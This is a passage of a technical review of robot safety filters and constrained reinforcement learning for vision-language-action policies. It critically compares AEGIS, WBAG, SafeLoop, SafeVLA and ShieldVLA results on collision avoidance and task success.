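The comparison measures the number of tasks saved by preventing collisions minus the number lost to the corrections. If the success rate stays the same, collisions may still have caused many failures, and the corrections may have caused about as many new ones.

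### How AEGIS corrects an action

Hu and colleagues call their filter for robot arms AEGIS. It builds a simple model of the main obstacle at the start of an episode and then checks every action against that model:

1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, receives the instruction and a camera image. The prompt asks for the single most critical obstacle, and the model answers with a short name such as "red milk carton".
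2. An object detector searches the image for that name, and AEGIS keeps the match with the highest confidence. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the matching pixels into points in space. AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the center and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
3. AEGIS computes the smallest ellipsoid that contains those points. The gripper's ellipsoid has a fixed size.
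4. Twenty times per second, AEGIS checks the policy's proposed motion against the limit on approach speed and corrects it if necessary.

The correction has a simple form if the gripper only shifts and doesn't rotate. Let n be the direction pointing straight away from the obstacle, with length 1. With h again as the gap between the ellipsoids, the robot carries out the motion

u = u_VLA + max(0, −10h − n·u_VLA) n

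The term n·u_VLA is the speed at which the policy would move the gripper away from the obstacle, so it is negative when the gripper is approaching. If the gripper approaches slowly enough, the maximum is zero and the action doesn't change.

If the policy drives the gripper straight at a vase, the gap shrinks as h(t) = h(0)e^(−10t). A gap of 1 cm becomes 0.07 mm after half a second, and the gripper has practically stopped. If the policy aims slightly to one side, the sideways motion remains and the gripper slides around the curved boundary. AEGIS doesn't plan a detour, so whether one happens depends on the direction in which the policy keeps driving the gripper.

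AEGIS also fails to prevent some collisions. Hu and colleagues attribute most of them to misidentifying or mislocating the obstacle, or to discarding so many points that the ellipsoid is too small. AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit something.

### Success in scenes built to obstruct

In LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, the arm rarely hits anything. Hu and colleagues therefore created SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either near the target object or directly in the arm's path. The benchmark has 50 randomized episodes for each of the 32 combinations of task and obstacle placement, or 1,600 in total. A collision doesn't end an episode.

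The base policy was π0.5. Hu and colleagues tested it with its full range of motion and again with translation only, meaning the gripper could shift but not rotate. They restricted it this way because most of the tasks involve reaching down from above.

| Group of tasks | Full motion, no filter | Full motion, AEGIS | Translation only, no filter | Translation only, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 59.3% | 68.5% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
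| Goal | 60.0% | 82.8% | 54.3% | 75.3% |
| Object | 57.5% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 80.3% |
| Long | 54.3% | 46.3% | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| Average | 57.8% | 67.5% | 50.9% | 68.1% |

AEGIS raised success by 17.2 percentage points with translation only and by 9.7 points with full motion. But restricting the base policy to translation had already lowered its success by 6.9 points, mostly on the long tasks. Compared with the unrestricted policy, AEGIS with translation only gained 10.3 points. On the long tasks, AEGIS raised success from 35.8% to 43.8% under the restriction, but the unrestricted policy completed 54.3% without any filter.

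The gain also depends on where the obstacles were placed. Without the filter, the arm collided with something in 83% of episodes. In the original LIBERO scenes, AEGIS would rarely need to intervene, so it could hardly raise success. The 9.7-point gain is therefore an estimate for scenes designed to obstruct the robot, and it is weak evidence of how much AEGIS would help in an average kitchen.

Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the filter, because without it the robot can knock over obstacles that then hide the target. They saw this most often in the Object tasks with the obstacle near the target. The 15-point gain on the Object tasks fits their account, but their conclusion that safety is a prerequisite for success is too strong. The unfiltered policy succeeded in 57.8% of episodes and avoided collisions in 17.1%, so at least 40.7% of all episodes succeeded despite a collision.

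They also cite shorter episodes as evidence that AEGIS keeps the arm from getting stuck. On the Goal tasks, the average length fell from 200 to 166 steps. But these averages include episodes that ran out of time, so more successes would lower them whatever the cause. On the long tasks, where success fell, the average rose from 421 to 455 steps.

### Repeat tests of AEGIS

Two other groups ran AEGIS on SafeLIBERO with π0.5 and found smaller gains. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) used the original code with a different vision-language model to name the obstacle. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) took the obstacle's name from the simulator, so naming errors can't explain its smaller gain.

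| Test | All tasks, no filter | All tasks, AEGIS | Goal tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 57.8% | 67.5% | 60.0% → 82.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
| Agarwal | 60.0% | 64.9% | | |
| Zhen and colleagues | 58.6% | 62.3% | 59.8% → 79.8% | 56.3% → 34.0% |

Agarwal found a gain about half the size of the original, and Zhen and colleagues found one of less than 4 points. The latter gain may be even smaller, because their overall figure for the unfiltered policy is slightly below 59.5%, the average across its four groups of tasks. The pattern across tasks is more stable than the average gain. In both tests with results broken down by task group, AEGIS helped greatly on the Goal tasks and hurt on the long ones.

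Agarwal's figures also make it possible to separate the benefit of fewer collisions from the cost of the corrections:

| | No filter | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 83.4% | 30.8% |
| Success in episodes with a collision | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| Success in collision-free episodes | 90.9% | 71.8% |
| Success in all episodes | 60.0% | 64.9% |

The drop in collisions would have added 19.5 points to overall success if the success rates in episodes with and without a collision had stayed at their unfiltered values, but the actual gain was 4.9 points. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the collision-free episodes, where success fell from 91% to 72%.

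Part of that fall probably comes from a change in which episodes are collision-free. Without a filter, the arm avoids the obstacle mainly when the obstacle happens to be out of its way, and those episodes are easy. AEGIS adds harder episodes to the collision-free group. The 19.5 points therefore probably overstate what preventing collisions could achieve, and the shortfall overstates the harm done by corrections.

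Few of the collisions were light touches. In the median collision without the filter, the obstacle moved about 15 cm. Even so, more than half of the episodes with a collision ended in success.

Zhen and colleagues went further, preventing nearly all collisions with a filter called WBAG. It protects the whole arm and whatever the gripper is holding. It also accounts for every object the task doesn't require the robot to touch, using shapes that fit each object more closely than an ellipsoid. In their tests, an episode counts as safe if none of these objects moves more than 1 cm. They compared WBAG with versions of the ellipsoid filter that use a newer object detector.

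| Filter | Safe episodes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 58.6% |
| Gripper protected against one obstacle, ellipsoids | 72.9% | 63.7% |
| Gripper protected against all objects, ellipsoids | 82.8% | 50.6% |
| WBAG | 97.4% | 60.1% |

With WBAG, the share of safe episodes rose by 76 points and success by only 1.5. Extending the ellipsoid filter from one obstacle to all objects made the robot safer but lowered success by 13 points. Each extra ellipsoid restricts where the robot can move, and some of the space it blocks is actually free. According to *VLPSA* (2026), the set of permitted actions can collapse when objects are hollow or curved, because their enclosing ellipsoids include a lot of empty space. WBAG's closer-fitting shapes may be why it protected more without lowering success.

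Agarwal also tested AEGIS around moving obstacles, in six conditions with 624 episodes each. Average success was almost the same without the filter (62.9%) and with it (62.6%), but the filter's effect varied by condition. When the obstacle stayed still, collisions fell by 61 percentage points and success rose by 9. When it moved 15 cm away during the episode, collisions fell by only 13 points and success fell by 12. AEGIS models the obstacle only once, at the start, so after the move it kept steering the gripper away from where the obstacle had been, which lowered success and did little to prevent collisions.

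### Trials on a real arm

Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a real arm, but they present those results in a video and give no success rates. In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues measured how the same kind of filter affects task success on a real robot. Their robot had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and in every trial an obstacle blocked the shortest path.

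They trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task. In the ordinary demonstrations, obstacles were present but out of the way, so the person guiding the arm went straight to the goal. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Task and policy | Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | Ordinary demonstrations, filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% |
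| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% |

The filter prevented all collisions, which had occurred in every trial without it, but it also halved the total number of successes, from 36 of 80 to 18 of 80. It hurt GR00T N1.5's performance less than π0.5's. On the sponge task, GR00T N1.5 succeeded in only one more trial with the filter than without it.

Huang and colleagues also scored partial progress on a scale from 0 to 1. On the sponge task, π0.5's average fell from 0.38 to 0.13 with the filter. The robot usually failed long before reaching the basket, so the filter interfered with more than the final placement.

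Agarwal's real-world trials, which used a different arm and a filter that protects more of it, were less discouraging. The arm touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 trials without the filter and 3 of 16 with it, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. The trials show no sign that the filter improved task completion, though a difference of two is too small to establish that it reduced it.

Differences in obstacle placement and in the effects of collisions could explain why the filter helped in SafeLIBERO and hurt in the real-robot trials of Huang and colleagues. In the real-robot trials, the obstacle always blocked the direct path, so the filter had to intervene every time. Some SafeLIBERO obstacles stood beside the target, where a small deflection may be enough. The real robot also still closed the drawer in 45% to 70% of trials when it pushed through an obstacle, whereas a fallen object in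 SafeLIBERO could hide the object the robot had to pick up.

### How corrections lead to unfamiliar positions

If every demonstration moves the arm straight from the sponge to the basket, the training data for an imitation policy only include arm positions on or near that line. When a filter lifts the arm over a box, the camera images differ from those in the demonstrations, so the policy's next action is less reliable and can move the arm even farther from the demonstrated positions.

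Many VLAs add to the problem by generating several actions at once. In Agarwal's tests, π0.5 returned ten actions per call and received no information about the filter's corrections until the next call. If the filter pushes the gripper 2 cm to the left on the third action, the remaining seven are still based on the original path, so a grasp aimed at the center of a mug may close on its rim.

Huang and colleagues describe the mismatch mathematically. Let p₀ be the distribution of situations in the ordinary demonstrations, and let p_S be the distribution of situations that arise when the filter is on. They measure the distance between two distributions by

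TV(q, r) = ∫ |q(s) − r(s)| ds

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. Now suppose a share β of the demonstrations follows other paths, with distribution p_ν. The distance from the mixed demonstrations to p_S is at most

(1 − β) TV(p₀, p_S) + β TV(p_ν, p_S)

If the varied demonstrations are closer to p_S than the ordinary ones, adding them brings the training data closer to what the robot will meet. For example, if 150 of 200 demonstrations are varied, β is 0.75. If the ordinary demonstrations are at a distance of 1.6 from p_S and the varied ones at 0.8, the mixture is at most 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.0 from p_S. Better coverage of the situations the robot will meet doesn't guarantee that it succeeds in them.

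To test the idea, Huang and colleagues replaced 150 of the 200 ordinary demonstrations. One set followed curved or sideways-shifted paths with no obstacle in the way. Another showed the arm passing above, to the left or to the right of an obstacle. The filter was on in all these trials:

| Task and policy | Ordinary demonstrations | Varied paths, no blocking obstacle | Paths around an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
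| Sponge, π0.5 | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Total successes rose from 18 of 80 to 57 with varied paths and 66 with paths around an obstacle. The number of demonstrations was the same, so the improvement came from their variety. Even varied demonstrations of a different task helped. After Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task, the policy closed the drawer in 65% of filtered trials.

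The recovery supports the explanation that corrections had led the policy into unfamiliar positions, but it doesn't fully isolate that cause, because the new demonstrations also changed what the policy did on its own. In the sponge task, π0.5 trained on varied paths avoided the obstacle in 80% of trials even without the filter, compared with none after ordinary training, so the filter presumably had less to correct. The higher success may therefore reflect both fewer corrections and a policy that tolerates them better.

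The recovery also can't be credited to the filter alone, because the policy had changed. Adding the filter without changing the policy lowered total success.

### Collision-free failures with better information

Poor perception is unlikely to be another reason why AEGIS doesn't help more in the simulated tasks in *VLA-Stem*, because the filter received the true positions of the obstacles. *VLA-Stem* also tuned the filter separately for each task and scenario to give the highest safe success rate, and ran 3,200 episodes per setting.

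With the version of AEGIS that protects the arm as well as the gripper, a robot trying to pick up a cube among fixed obstacles collided in 22.5% of episodes, succeeded without a collision in 15.2%, and failed without a collision in the remaining 62%. Across three tasks with fixed or moving obstacles, 31% to 62% of episodes failed without a collision.

*VLA-Stem* doesn't report how many episodes succeeded with a collision, so the filter's effect on the ordinary success rate is unknown. But even if every episode with a collision had succeeded, the filtered robot would have picked up the cube in at most 38% of episodes, compared with 72% for the same base policy without obstacles. Avoiding collisions was therefore far from enough to restore the policy's normal performance.

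*VLA-Stem* reports that an inspection of the failures found two common problems. Corrections close to the cube interrupted the precise motion needed to grasp it, and large obstacles forced the arm so far off its usual path that the policy couldn't recover. The paper compares AEGIS with its own competing method, but AEGIS was tuned in a way that should have worked in its favor.

A filter could avoid some of these problems by returning the robot to a position already familiar to the policy. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach. The system uses recent camera images and joint positions to estimate how likely a hazard is and how soon it might occur. About once per second, a small controller decides whether to continue, save the arm's current position or move the arm back to a saved one. The base policy samples its actions partly at random, so it may take different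 actions after a retreat.

Lou and colleagues trained the hazard predictor and the controller but kept the base policy frozen. They tested each combination on 24 simulated tasks with 16 episodes per task:

| Base policy | Success, alone | Success, with SafeLoop | Episodes with a robot hazard, alone | Episodes with a robot hazard, with SafeLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 67.7% | 68.2% | 22.9% | 5.7% |
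| π0 | 59.4% | 59.6% | 20.8% | 5.2% |

The robot hazards are collisions, getting stuck and uncontrolled motion. For π0, hazards to objects, such as dropping or toppling them, also fell from 30.2% to 6.8% of episodes. But OpenVLA-OFT completed only two more episodes out of 384, and π0 completed one more.

The near-zero change is surprising, because these events sound like they would ruin a task. Lou and colleagues point out that SafeLoop doesn't make the policy more skilled, so ordinary failures such as missed grasps remain. Such a failure may also cause the hazard. If the robot is about to drop a cup it can't grasp properly, moving the arm back prevents the drop but gives the same policy another chance to fail. Retreats also take time, which could cancel some of the benefit.

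The timing of interventions mattered. When Lou and colleagues removed the camera images from the predictor, π0's success rate fell by 17 percentage points to 42.7%, although robot hazards still decreased to 14.6% and object hazards to 21.9%. A version that simply stopped when it detected a hazard almost never succeeded.

### Did collisions cause FLaRe's failures?

SafeVLA's evidence about collisions and failure is weaker than a filter test, because nobody blocked collisions while keeping the policy fixed. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between FLaRe's violations and its success, so violations statistically account for about 15% of the variation in success. The correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the violations or the failures came first.

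A robot that can't find its target keeps moving, so failed episodes could have more violations simply because they last longer. Suppose a robot collides once every 50 steps on average and collisions never affect the task. A success after 150 steps then has about 3 violations, and a failure at the 600-step limit has about 12. If 82% of episodes succeed and the collisions occur at random, the correlation between success and violations is about −0.85. This is much stronger than FLaRe's correlation, even though the collisions cause no failures.

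FLaRe averaged 71.68 violations per episode on the nearly impossible tasks and 12.36 on ordinary navigation, which supports this reading. The unfamiliar goals and instructions caused these failures, and the collisions accompanied the failures.

A robot wandering about after losing its way could also generate most of FLaRe's ordinary violations. FLaRe failed in 17.8% of navigation episodes. If each failed episode had 71.68 violations, failures alone would add an average of 0.178 × 71.68 = 12.8 violations per episode, slightly more than the actual average. Ordinary failures must have had fewer than 71.68 violations on average, since some successful episodes had violations too.

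Collisions probably caused some failures too, since most of FLaRe's violations occurred in corners, where a robot can get stuck. The two effects can also reinforce each other, as when a lost robot wanders into a corner and gets stuck. Counting violations only up to a fixed step, or dividing them by episode length, would remove much of the effect of time.

For the constrained policy, the correlation was only −0.18. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this policy's safety was largely independent of task success, because the correlation's p-value of 0.014 missed their 1% threshold for statistical significance. It would have met the common 5% threshold. A weaker correlation was also to be expected because the constrained policy had few violations and often stopped moving after a while on impossible tasks, which left failed episodes less time to accumulate violations.

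Even if most of FLaRe's violations were a consequence of failure, collisions could still explain SafeVLA's small gain. FLaRe failed in about 119 of the 543 test episodes, and SafeVLA succeeded in about 17 more episodes than FLaRe did, so avoiding collisions would have to turn only about one in seven of FLaRe's failures into successes. The filter tests don't rule this out, because they don't let the policy train on the detours that the filter forces it to take. With constrained fine-tuning, the policy practices its own detours during training, so it is familiar with the positions they lead to.

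## Safety costs as a training signal

Constrained fine-tuning lets a policy practice detours around obstacles. Every violation during training also changes the network's weights, so a safety cost could make the robot more skilled even at tasks where it would never have hit anything.

### Feedback, exploration and regularization

Task reward is often too rare to learn from quickly. The base policy of Zhang and colleagues fetched the requested object in only 14% of episodes, so at the start of training about six in seven attempts received no task reward, whether the robot had come within reach of the object or driven into a wall. A collision cost gives feedback at the step where the robot made its mistake. If this feedback matters, the constrained policy should learn faster, with the largest gain on tasks where the policy rarely succeeds, and even a crude collision penalty should provide part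 of the benefit.

A cost could also steer exploration, the trying out of different actions during training. A robot that wedges itself into a corner at step 50 may spend the remaining 550 steps pushing against a wall and learn nothing about mugs. If collisions are penalized, it learns to avoid corners and practices more where it can still succeed. If so, the gain should be large where the robot can't free itself and small where it bounces off and carries on. The gain should also shrink with longer training, since a policy trained on task reward alone can eventually learn to avoid corners too.

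A focus on safety can also discourage exploration. For example, a robot that avoids every narrow gap won't find a kitchen that can only be reached through one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes this as a dilemma, because a robot usually has to explore to learn which behavior is safe.

Regularization limits how closely a policy can fit the peculiarities of its training scenes, such as the width of their door frames. If a collision cost helps by regularizing the policy, task success should rise little, or perhaps even fall, in the training houses, and rise more the less familiar the test houses are.

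### Why a collision penalty can change the best policy

Reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to speed up learning, can go wrong. In an early experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress toward a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of extra reward never changes which policy is best:

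F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, such as minus the distance to the mug. With this potential, the robot gains a small reward for each step toward the mug and loses it for each step away.

The proof is short. Over an episode of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

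Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

because every term in between cancels. If the potential is zero once the episode is over, the total is −Φ(s_0). This depends only on where the robot started, so it is the same for every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. Riding in a loop no longer pays. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: any other added reward can make a worse policy come out best, unless one knows more about the task.

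Potential-based rewards can still make learning faster, though they don't change which behavior is best. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that they have the same effect as starting certain learning methods with better initial estimates of how good each action is.

A collision penalty is not a potential-based reward. Suppose the robot can get from the hallway to the same spot in the kitchen in 10 steps with or without scraping the door frame. Any potential-based reward gives both trips the same total, γ^10 Φ(kitchen) − Φ(hallway). A penalty of λ per collision lowers the total only for the trip with the scrape, so no choice of Φ can reproduce it.

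The penalty may therefore change which policy is best, which could raise or lower task success. In the earlier two-route example, it could correct a reward that favored speed too strongly. But if the clear route succeeded 70% of the time and the cluttered route, with its 4 collisions, succeeded 80% of the time, a penalty above 0.025 per collision would favor the clear route (ignoring the discount) and so lower success.

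A potential function can keep the feedback without changing the best policy. If the state includes a running count n of collisions, the potential Φ = −λn subtracts λ from the reward for each collision (again ignoring the discount) and adds the whole amount back when the episode ends. This is useless as a safety measure because the penalties cancel out. It would still be an informative experiment, since any gain in success would have to come from the feedback itself.

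### Robots that learned with constraints before VLAs

Early researchers in constrained learning mostly aimed to prevent harm and accepted lower task performance as a result. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected developers to train more systems in the real world, where trial and error can injure people. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of simulated tasks for measuring progress on this problem. In a typical task, a simple vehicle collects rewards while avoiding dangerous regions, and its cost rises by 1 each time it enters one.

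In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) class these tasks as tightly constrained, meaning that the policy with the most reward breaks the limit, so the best policy within the limit must earn less. According to their summary of the 2019 results, a simple Lagrangian method found policies that met the limit and still earned "nontrivial returns". This was a respectable result for safety, but nobody reported that constraints raised rewards.

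Sun and colleagues contrast this with loose constraints, which the best policy satisfies anyway. A robot that has fallen can't walk, so the best walker stays upright with or without a rule against falling. The rule can still make that policy easier to find, because training no longer wastes time on situations where the robot can't succeed.

Their method ends an episode as soon as the robot breaks a rule. For a simplified case, they compare the regret of learning with and without this cutoff. Regret is the reward lost during learning compared with always using the best policy. In the worst case,

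regret without cutoff / regret with cutoff ≥ |S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1)

where |S| is the number of possible states and |S_c| the number of forbidden ones. If 400 of 1,000 states are forbidden, the ratio is at least 1,000/601, or about 1.7. The result assumes that a robot which enters a forbidden state can never leave the forbidden area, so it describes true dead ends. A household robot that brushes against a chair and drives on isn't in one.

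Sun and colleagues then trained three simulated walkers, including a humanoid, with and without the cutoff. Both learning methods they tried taught the robots to walk only when a fall ended the episode. This is strong evidence that keeping a robot out of dead ends can determine whether it learns at all. However, the cutoff was already standard for these walkers, so here a safety rule restored normal performance rather than exceeding it. Sun and colleagues also warn that early cutoffs limit the robot's experience to a small part of its surroundings. They gave the network a memory of recent steps to help it cope with unfamiliar situations.

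Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, reported an earlier case in which a safety method beat unconstrained learning. Their method uses two policies. A task policy learns only from task reward, and a recovery policy takes over when a separate network estimates that the proposed action is too likely to lead to a violation. In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a red block from a group without toppling the others. During training, Recovery RL with a learned model of the robot's movements had more successes and fewer violations than every alternative, including a policy trained for the task alone.

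The comparison favored Recovery RL in two ways. Recovery RL began with up to 20,000 recorded steps that included violations, and the unconstrained policy was not given this data. A violation also ended the episode, so toppling a block ruled out success by definition. In a harder version with a moving obstacle, Recovery RL no longer had the most successes.

When the recovery policy overrode the task policy, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the task policy as if its own proposed action had produced the result. Without this relabeling, the task policy kept proposing the same unsafe actions and rarely succeeded. Likewise, a policy can learn to work with a safety filter only if training connects the actions it proposes with what the filter does to them.

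Strict cutoffs, which remove all future reward at any violation, failed on a more complicated robot. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot under more than 60 limits on joint forces, speeds, contacts and style of movement. The robot always broke some limit at the start of training, so it had no reward to learn from and its total reward stayed at zero.

Their solution makes the cutoff gradual. At each step, the current and all future rewards shrink by a factor of 1 − δ, where

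δ = max over i of p_i × min(1, violation of limit i / largest recent violation of limit i)

and p_i is the strongest cutoff allowed for limit i. For most limits, p_i rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. With p_i at 0.25, a violation 40% as large as the recent maximum gives δ = 0.1. Ten such steps in a row leave 0.9^10, or 35%, of the later reward. The robot loses more for larger violations, but it can still learn how to recover from them.

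With gradual cutoffs, the robot earned a total reward of 683 in simulation and exceeded its joint-force limit 0.5% of the time. With a method that adds penalties to the training objective, it earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. On a real obstacle course, it mattered even more where the constraints applied. The robot succeeded 34% of the time when rules about style, such as keeping the body level, applied everywhere, because it can't stay level while climbing a platform as high as its own body. It succeeded 79% of the time when those rules applied only on flat ground.

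Chane-Sane and colleagues compared ways of applying constraints but trained no robot without them, so they didn't measure the benefit of having constraints. *SoloParkour* (2024) used the same method and again tightened the softer limits over time, which let the robot discover agile movements early and made it obey the limits later. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues trained several kinds of legged robot while tuning only one reward coefficient, because limits replaced many of the reward terms that engineers otherwise have to balance by hand.

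### SafeVLA with other penalties and budgets

If the feedback from costs were enough to improve learning, FLaRe should do better with a simple penalty for each violation. Zhang and colleagues trained such a version:

| Task | FLaRe success | FLaRe success with penalty | FLaRe violations per episode | Violations with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 82.2% | 75.0% | 12.36 | 4.76 |
| Pick-up | 91.2% | 91.8% | 7.08 | 7.50 |
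| Fetching | 60.5% | 45.0% | 43.36 | 18.19 |

The penalty removed about 60% of the violations on navigation and fetching, but success fell by 7.2 and 15.5 percentage points respectively. The drop on fetching amounts to about 27 of 172 episodes, too many to be due to chance in which episodes were tested. Fetching had the largest loss, although the feedback explanation implies it should have had the largest gain, because its reward was the rarest at the start of training.

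A simple calculation that ignores the discount suggests why. Suppose success adds 1 to the score and each violation subtracts λ. A robot that stands still scores 0, so trying is worthwhile only if the success rate exceeds λ times the average number of violations. At FLaRe's rates, λ must therefore be below 0.822/12.36 = 0.067 for navigation, 0.129 for pick-up and 0.014 for fetching. With a penalty of 0.05, the average fetching attempt would score 0.605 − 0.05 × 43.36, or about −1.6, so training would push the robot toward doing less. The lower a task's limit, the more it was hurt, with fetching hurt most and pick-up not at all.

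An adaptive Lagrange multiplier avoids some of this harm. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with various fixed weights, and none that met the same cost limit succeeded as often as the policy with the adaptive weight. In the standard theory, the best policy under a cost limit is also optimal for some fixed weight. The advantage of adapting must therefore come from the course of training, or from the tested weights having missed the right value.

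The rule for adapting the weight matters too. Zhang and colleagues tried two alternatives. The augmented Lagrangian adds a further penalty for exceeding the budget, and the PID Lagrangian also reacts to how the excess has built up and how fast it is changing. Averaged over the three tasks, success was 81.7% with the augmented version and 78.5% with the PID version, compared with 81.0% for the standard rule and 78.0% for FLaRe. On pick-up, the PID version reached 86.2%, five points below FLaRe. Average success varied by 3.2 points across the three update rules, slightly more than SafeVLA's 3.0-point lead over FLaRe, though some of that variation may be random differences between training runs.

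Stricter budgets did not raise success either. Zhang and colleagues compared budgets of 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's violations on navigation. Tighter budgets produced fewer violations, but the tightest may have reduced success somewhat.

These experiments give little support to the idea that a cost improves learning merely by adding information. The same cost signal lowered success when its weight was wrong, and was accompanied by a small gain when the weight adapted. SafeVLA's success exceeded that of the penalized FLaRe by 11.5 points on navigation and 18.7 on fetching, but exceeded that of FLaRe without any cost by about 3 points on average. Careful weighting clearly prevents a loss, but the evidence that it produces a gain is much weaker.

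The training curves don't show whether safety costs helped SafeVLA learn the task. Its success on navigation rose fastest during the first million steps, as its violations were dropping below the limit. This would be expected if the costs provided useful feedback, but reinforcement learning often improves a pretrained policy fastest at the start anyway. Only a matching curve for FLaRe could distinguish between these explanations.

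### Unfamiliar scenes as a test of regularization

If the safety constraints acted as regularization, SafeVLA's lead over FLaRe should have grown in unfamiliar surroundings, but it shrank to 2 percentage points in the 81 new types of scene. Most of that lead came from stores, where SafeVLA succeeded 42% of the time and FLaRe 33%. Across the other five groups of scenes, which included homes, workplaces and public buildings, the lead averaged less than 1 point.

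The test with reworded instructions suggests the opposite, because the lead grew to about 18 points. But rewording doesn't change the houses. There is no obvious reason why a collision cost would help a robot understand synonyms, although it may limit the damage when a confused robot wanders.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether training had improved behavior it did not target. They used GPT-4, a language model, to identify new kinds of undesirable behavior in recordings. One was movement without progress, such as spinning or rocking in place. FLaRe averaged 5.36 such events per episode and SafeVLA 0.24. A robot that spins less has more steps left for its task, which could raise its success rate. However, the original safety rules already covered 95% of these events, so the improvement is mostly in behavior that training did target. It therefore provides little evidence about whether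 the constraint taught more general skills.

### Reward in safe states, recovery elsewhere

Because ShieldVLA, the method of Tayal and Nambi, trains for reward only in states it estimates to be safe and for recovery elsewhere, it avoids having to weigh reward against cost in every situation. The estimate starts from a safety margin ℓ, which is positive while the robot is safe and negative during a violation. The safety value of a state s is

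V(s) = max over π of min over t of γ^t ℓ(s_t)

A robot's safety value is the worst margin that lies ahead if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Suppose it has 20 cm of clearance but is moving so fast that even the hardest braking would take it 3 cm past the limit. Ignoring the discount, its safety value is −3 cm. An ordinary collision cost would still be zero at that moment.

A network learns to estimate this value for each camera image and action. If the estimate for the policy's preferred action is above a threshold, the update uses only task reward. Otherwise, a recovery update shifts the action to raise the estimate. A weight that rises and falls with the violations, like a Lagrange multiplier, scales only the recovery updates. In SafeVLA, by contrast, a high multiplier reduces the weight on the task even when the robot is crossing an empty room.

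Camera images don't include safety margins, so Tayal and Nambi estimate them by having a vision-language model score each image. For a small wheeled robot, the model rates how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading toward it, and how much room there is to get around it, among other things. A simple statistical model then converts the weighted scores into a margin, using only a record of which episodes contained a violation.

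To test the switch between reward and recovery, Tayal and Nambi kept the safety estimate and the image scores the same but used them as a penalty in every state. They ran this comparison on a simulated TurtleBot, which had to reach a colored ball with an obstacle in the way:

| Training | Safe success rate | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 30% | 22.2 |
| Penalty in every state | 33% | 7.8 |
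| Reward in safe states, recovery elsewhere | 54% | 6.9 |

The penalty removed about two-thirds of the safety cost but hardly raised the number of safe successes. Switching led to 21 percentage points more safe successes at a similar safety cost. Rare reward can't explain the difference, because this robot received reward at every step for moving closer to the ball and facing the right way. More likely, the penalty weakened the pursuit of the ball even where nothing was in danger.

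These are safe success rates, so switching may have brought the robot to the ball more often, or may only have made more of the robot's arrivals safe. The comparison also covers only one robot and one task.

An intermediate switching threshold works best. In a simulated car that steers around circular obstacles, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.05 increased success from 42% to 46% and reduced the cost from 4.24 to 0.82. Raising it further to 0.20 lowered success to 37%. The initial gain is only about 8 of 200 episodes, but the later decline fits the pattern seen with SafeVLA's tightest budget and the legged robot's strict cutoffs.

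Tayal and Nambi also replaced the graded image scores with a yes-or-no signal that reported only whether the robot had collided:

| Task | Safe success, graded | Safe success, yes-or-no | Cost, graded | Cost, yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot navigation | 54% | 31% | 6.90 | 2.80 |
| Household navigation | 68% | 65% | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| Household fetching | 49% | 60% | 5.50 | 7.14 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 45% | 25% | 3.50 | 1.20 |

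They conclude that the yes-or-no signal made task performance collapse on three of the four tasks, but the numbers support this for only two. On household navigation, the difference was only 3 points, and on fetching, performance was 11 points better with the yes-or-no signal.

Where the yes-or-no signal did badly, it also produced the lowest safety cost, which suggests that the robot was too cautious. A signal that changes only at the moment of contact doesn't indicate how close a collision is. Tayal and Nambi think this made the robot switch to recovery too early, which kept it from pursuing its task in places that were safe.

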